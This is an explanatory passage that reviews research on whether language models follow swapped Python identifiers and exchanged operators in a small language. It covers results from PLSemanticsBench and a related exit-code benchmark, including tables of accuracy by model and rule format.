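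Anthropic's claude-instant and claude chose the correct program 10 to 18% of the time, and claude did better. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 chose it less than 4% of the time and occasionally gave invalid replies. Neither company had published the sizes of its models, but claude and gpt-4 were plausibly the larger ones. The improvement with size at Anthropic is therefore based on two models and a guess about which was larger. The two OpenAI scores were so close to zero that they could not differ much.

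A model that always answered "1" would score 50%, because each correct program appeared once in each position. The OpenAI models scored below 4%, so they could tell the two programs apart and nearly always chose the wrong one.

Claude's higher scores are harder to interpret because the published percentages combine the two orders. The Claude models may have recognised some of the correct programs, or they may just have been less consistent. A model that answered "1" in both orders on 36% of the items and chose the usual body on all the others would score 18% without ever following the swap line.

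The wording may also have lowered the scores. "More likely to be correct" suggests that a guess is acceptable, and in nearly all real code the usual body would be the better guess. The prompt didn't mention the swap line or include a question about what either program would do, and the model had to answer without working through the problem first. However, the two programs differed only in the exchanged names, so the model could see which part to check. A programmer who took the question literally would have no reason to pick the usual body. The test seems to have measured the models' immediate responses more than what they could work out.

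The authors warn that the 18% result may not be comparable with the zero accuracy of the models scored by probability, so it is not necessarily an improvement. The probability score adds up preferences over a whole body, whereas in the forced choice the model reads both bodies and then produces one digit. No model took both tests, so there is no result that connects the two scores.

### Explaining the swap and then ignoring it

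The authors also tried by hand to lead OpenAI's models to the right answer. They gave text-davinci-003 two functions that correctly followed `len, print = print, len`. Next came a new swap line, `any, all = all, any`, and the start of a function that should return true if every element of `x` is positive and at least one element of `y` is negative. The model wrote:

```
return all(x > 0) and any(y < 0)
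```

The model's line does not account for the second swap. A correct version would be `return any(i > 0 for i in x) and all(i < 0 for i in y)`. The model's line also contains `x > 0`, which raises an error when `x` is an ordinary list. Further runs repeated the swap error, and switching to the larger Codex model, code-davinci-002, did not help.

The two examples used a different pair of functions from the test, so the model could not succeed by copying `len(print(x))` and had to work out the general rule. That is a fair task, but the paper reports only this one test function. The printed prompt also lacks the colon after `def bar(x, y)`, though that probably didn't cause this error.

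ChatGPT incorrectly completed the `print_len` example with `print(len(x))`. When asked what the first line did, it explained correctly that calling `len` would now run `print`, and calling `print` would run `len`, but then maintained that its completion was right. It was also offered both versions by name, asked to think step by step, and told that a specific step was wrong.

In its step-by-step explanation, ChatGPT applied the swap to only one of the two names. It said the inner `len` returned the length of `x` as usual. It described the outer `print` as "actually the len function" but said it still printed the result. ChatGPT accepted each correction, then presented `print(len(x))` as the correct program again.

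GPT-4 did better than the paper reports. It also began with `print(len(x))` and described the swap line correctly. When asked whether its completion was right, it conceded the mistake and offered `len(x)`, which after the swap prints `x` itself rather than its length. When asked again, it gave the correct answer on its third attempt, `len(print(x))`, and explained both calls correctly. The paper's main text nevertheless says that the models could not provide the correct continuation, and the appendix that contains this conversation says that GPT-4 failed even with hints.

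That success is weak evidence of understanding. A question like "is len(x) correct?" suggests that the answer is no, and there are only a few sensible ways to combine two functions. A model that changed its answer whenever someone questioned it would soon reach the right one. Still, GPT-4's last explanation was accurate, and ChatGPT never reached the right answer even with much stronger hints. Each result comes from a single conversation, so another run might have gone differently.

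ChatGPT could state the rule but not use it because writing the function is harder than describing the line. Describing it is a fairly ordinary task, since Python tutorials often explain assignments of the form `a, b = b, a`. To write the function, the model has to use the new meaning exactly where the old one makes a different word much more probable. A correct description of the swap is therefore poor evidence that a model will follow it.

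The forced choice can also understate a model's ability. GPT-4 almost never picked the correct program when it could reply only with a number, but it eventually wrote a correct program in conversation.

Chavan and Mondal (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Recognize Python Identifier Swaps in Their Generated Code?*, questioned ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard and Gemini Pro about swaps over several turns, and used Pylint to assess the quality of code the models wrote. They found that models that write better code can be worse at recognising swaps. They call the finding preliminary, and a manual comparison of three chatbots cannot establish a trend.

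### A small language with exchanged operators

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, ran a much more controlled test of the same problem. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small language called C\*, with integer variables, arithmetic, comparisons, if-else statements and while loops. In the main task, the model is given a program and a complete set of formal rules for running it, and has to predict the final value of every variable. One wrong value makes the whole answer wrong.

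The researchers wrote the rules in two formats. In small-step semantics, each rule covers one tiny operation, so addition takes three rules, one to evaluate the left side, one to evaluate the right side, and one to add the results. K semantics has one rule for addition and leaves the smaller steps implicit. The small-step version of C\* has 78 rules and the K version has 36.

They then changed what the symbols mean. KeywordSwap exchanges the meanings of six pairs of operators:

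- `+` and `-`
- `*` and `/`
- `<` and `>`
- `<=` and `>=`
- `==` and `!=`
- `&&` (and) and `||` (or)

Suppose `a` is 7 and `b` is 2, and the program computes `c = (a + b)`. Under KeywordSwap, `c` is 5. A later `if (c > 3)` skips its first branch, because `>` means "less than" and 5 is not less than 3. With the usual meanings, `c` would be 9 and the branch would run.

KeywordObf replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian-Albanian script, which rarely appears in training data. The rules give each letter the meaning of the symbol it replaces.

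Both versions make a model look up meanings in the prompt. KeywordObf is harder in one respect, since it also replaces words such as `while` and `break`, which KeywordSwap leaves unchanged. KeywordObf's unfamiliar letters have no usual meaning for a model to fall back on, so $b$, in the notation of the previous section, is close to zero. If models simply couldn't follow formal rules, they should do at least as badly on KeywordObf as on KeywordSwap. A lower score on KeywordSwap therefore points to a conflict with what the model learned in training.

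The Python test has no such comparison. It would need a version that gives the two functions meaningless names, for instance with `blick, dorp = len, print`.

Two checks support this reading. In the first, models matched formal rules to plain-English descriptions, with five options per question. Most scored nearly 100% in all three versions, so most could read the notation. In the second, the researchers replaced rare letters, which can take several tokens each and lengthen the prompt, with symbols that took one token each. GPT-4o-mini's direct-answer score fell slightly, from 8.4% to 7.0% with small-step rules and from 8.2% to 6.2% with K rules, so token length doesn't explain the low scores.

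The table gives accuracy in per cent on 162 short programs, which the researchers adapted from solutions to coding exercises. In each cell, the first number is for K rules and the second is for small-step rules. Qwen and QwQ are Alibaba models, and the DeepSeek-Qwen models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further to reason.

| Model | Usual meanings | KeywordSwap | KeywordObf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
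| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 26, 24 | 6, 6 | 8, 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 78, 65 | 2, 3 | 38, 27 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, step by step | 70, 68 | 2, 4 | 48, 41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, step by step | 77, 69 | 8, 3 | 56, 33 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 81, 58 | 2, 2 | 40, 29 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93, 95 | 21, 3 | 72, 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98, 98 | 71, 7 | 82, 86 |
| o3-mini | 100, 100 | 41, 63 | 84, 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99, 100 | 79, 79 | 94, 99 |
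| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100, 99 | 97, 98 | 94, 100 |

GPT-4o-mini's 6% for direct answers is not very informative by itself, because the model got only about a quarter of the programs right even with the usual meanings. Its step-by-step scores are more informative. Writing out the steps raised its accuracy to 78% and 65% with the usual meanings and also helped a good deal with the unfamiliar letters, but accuracy on KeywordSwap stayed near zero.

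The other three non-reasoning models followed the same pattern. Step-by-step prompting raised their accuracy by 36 to 52 percentage points when operators had their usual meanings, but none got above 8% on KeywordSwap. They traced programs much better but apparently still read `+` as addition. ChatGPT made a similar mistake in its step-by-step defence of `print(len(x))`.

The reasoning models' results varied widely. DeepSeek-Qwen 14B did no better on KeywordSwap than the models that were only given a step-by-step prompt, so training a model to reason did not always solve the problem. GPT-5-mini scored 79% in both formats. The conflict almost disappeared for Gemini 2.5 Pro on short programs.

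The format of the rules sometimes mattered as much as the model. QwQ 32B scored 71% on KeywordSwap with K rules but 7% with small-step rules, even though it could follow small-step rules with the unfamiliar letters, where it scored 86%. This is possibly because small-step rules use the same kind of plus sign for the program's symbol and for ordinary arithmetic, so a model could lose track of which signs have changed meaning. K rules mark ordinary addition as `+Int`. But o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, so this can't be the whole explanation. If the researchers had tested only one format, they could have overestimated or underestimated QwQ's robustness.

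#### Did size matter?

The Qwen models allow a rough comparison of sizes. With direct answers, the 14-billion-parameter model got 6% on KeywordSwap in both formats and the 32-billion model got 4%. This difference is about three programs out of 162, so it is weak evidence of slight inverse scaling. With step-by-step prompting, the larger model did better in one format and slightly worse in the other. Among the DeepSeek versions, the larger model did clearly better with K rules (21% against 2%) and about the same with small-step rules.

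These results don't show that larger models got worse, but accuracy was already close to zero in most of the comparisons, so it had little room to fall. The same was true of the Python test, where the trend appeared only in the loss. PLSemanticsBench reports no such measure, so its results can't show whether a larger model assigned more probability to its wrong answers.

#### Longer programs

The researchers also tested the models on programs from a fuzzer, a tool that generates random but valid programs. The median program has 794 lines, with if-else statements nested seven deep. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was nearly perfect on short programs, scored 69% on these with the usual meanings, but only 26% (K rules) and 39% (small-step rules) on KeywordSwap. GPT-5-mini fell from 51% to 14% with K rules and from 55% to 17% with small-step rules.

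The number of execution steps alone does not seem to explain the fall. A third set of programs, which an AI model translated from C++, ran for almost as many steps as the generated ones (medians of 180 and 190), yet Gemini got 85% and 87% of them right under KeywordSwap. The generated programs have much longer code and deeper nesting. General unfamiliarity is also part of the difficulty, since Gemini's accuracy fell to 49% and 47% with the unfamiliar letters.

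The scores on long programs come from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't measure what AI can do now.

### Spotting programs that cannot run

Predicting the final value of every variable is hard even with ordinary rules, so Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, tried a simpler task with the same language. The model has to decide whether a program is valid and, if not, name the rule it breaks.

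The dataset has 491 valid programs and five invalid versions of each. Each invalid version has a different error: division by zero, remainder after division by zero (`%`), an undeclared variable, `break` outside a loop, or `continue` outside a loop. Random guessing scores about 17%. The table shows percentage accuracy on short programs for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models, with K rules and step-by-step prompting.

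| Size (billions of parameters) | Usual meanings | KeywordSwap | KeywordObf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 32 | 25 | 16 |
| 7 | 69 | 49 | 32 |
| 14 | 96 | 74 | 78 |
| 32 | 99 | 81 | 72 |

Larger models mostly did better on KeywordSwap in the other families too. With direct answers and K rules, Mistral's Ministral 3 models scored 47%, 66% and 75% at 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek-Qwen was an exception, scoring 71% with small-step rules at both 14 and 32 billion parameters.

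This time KeywordObf lowered accuracy more than KeywordSwap. Across all models and both rule formats, the median loss on short programs was 32 percentage points with the unfamiliar symbols and 19 with the exchanged operators. The choice of errors probably explains the apparent conflict with PLSemanticsBench. KeywordSwap exchanges `*` and `/` but leaves `%`, `break`, `continue` and variable declarations unchanged. Only the division-by-zero programs depend on a swapped operator. KeywordObf also replaces `break` and `continue`, so a model has to recognize them by new symbols.

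A model that ignored the swap could therefore still classify five of every six programs correctly, or 83%. The best KeywordSwap score on short programs was 81%, although several models had reached 97% or more with the usual meanings. These models may have missed nearly every division by zero that used the `*` sign. Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero fell under KeywordSwap, and they attribute the drop to a bias towards the standard meaning.

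The rise with model size is weak evidence that larger models are better at accepting swapped meanings, because most of it could come from larger models doing better on the five-sixths of the test that involve no conflict.

### The original Python items

A short literature search found no rerun of the 1,000 Python items on models from 2025 or 2026. The forced-choice test would be cheap to repeat, since the runs on the two OpenAI chat models cost about $40 in 2023. A repeat would be more informative if it let each model reason before answering and reported the two orders separately. Asking what each program does, instead of which is "more likely to be correct", would also remove the ambiguity in the original question.
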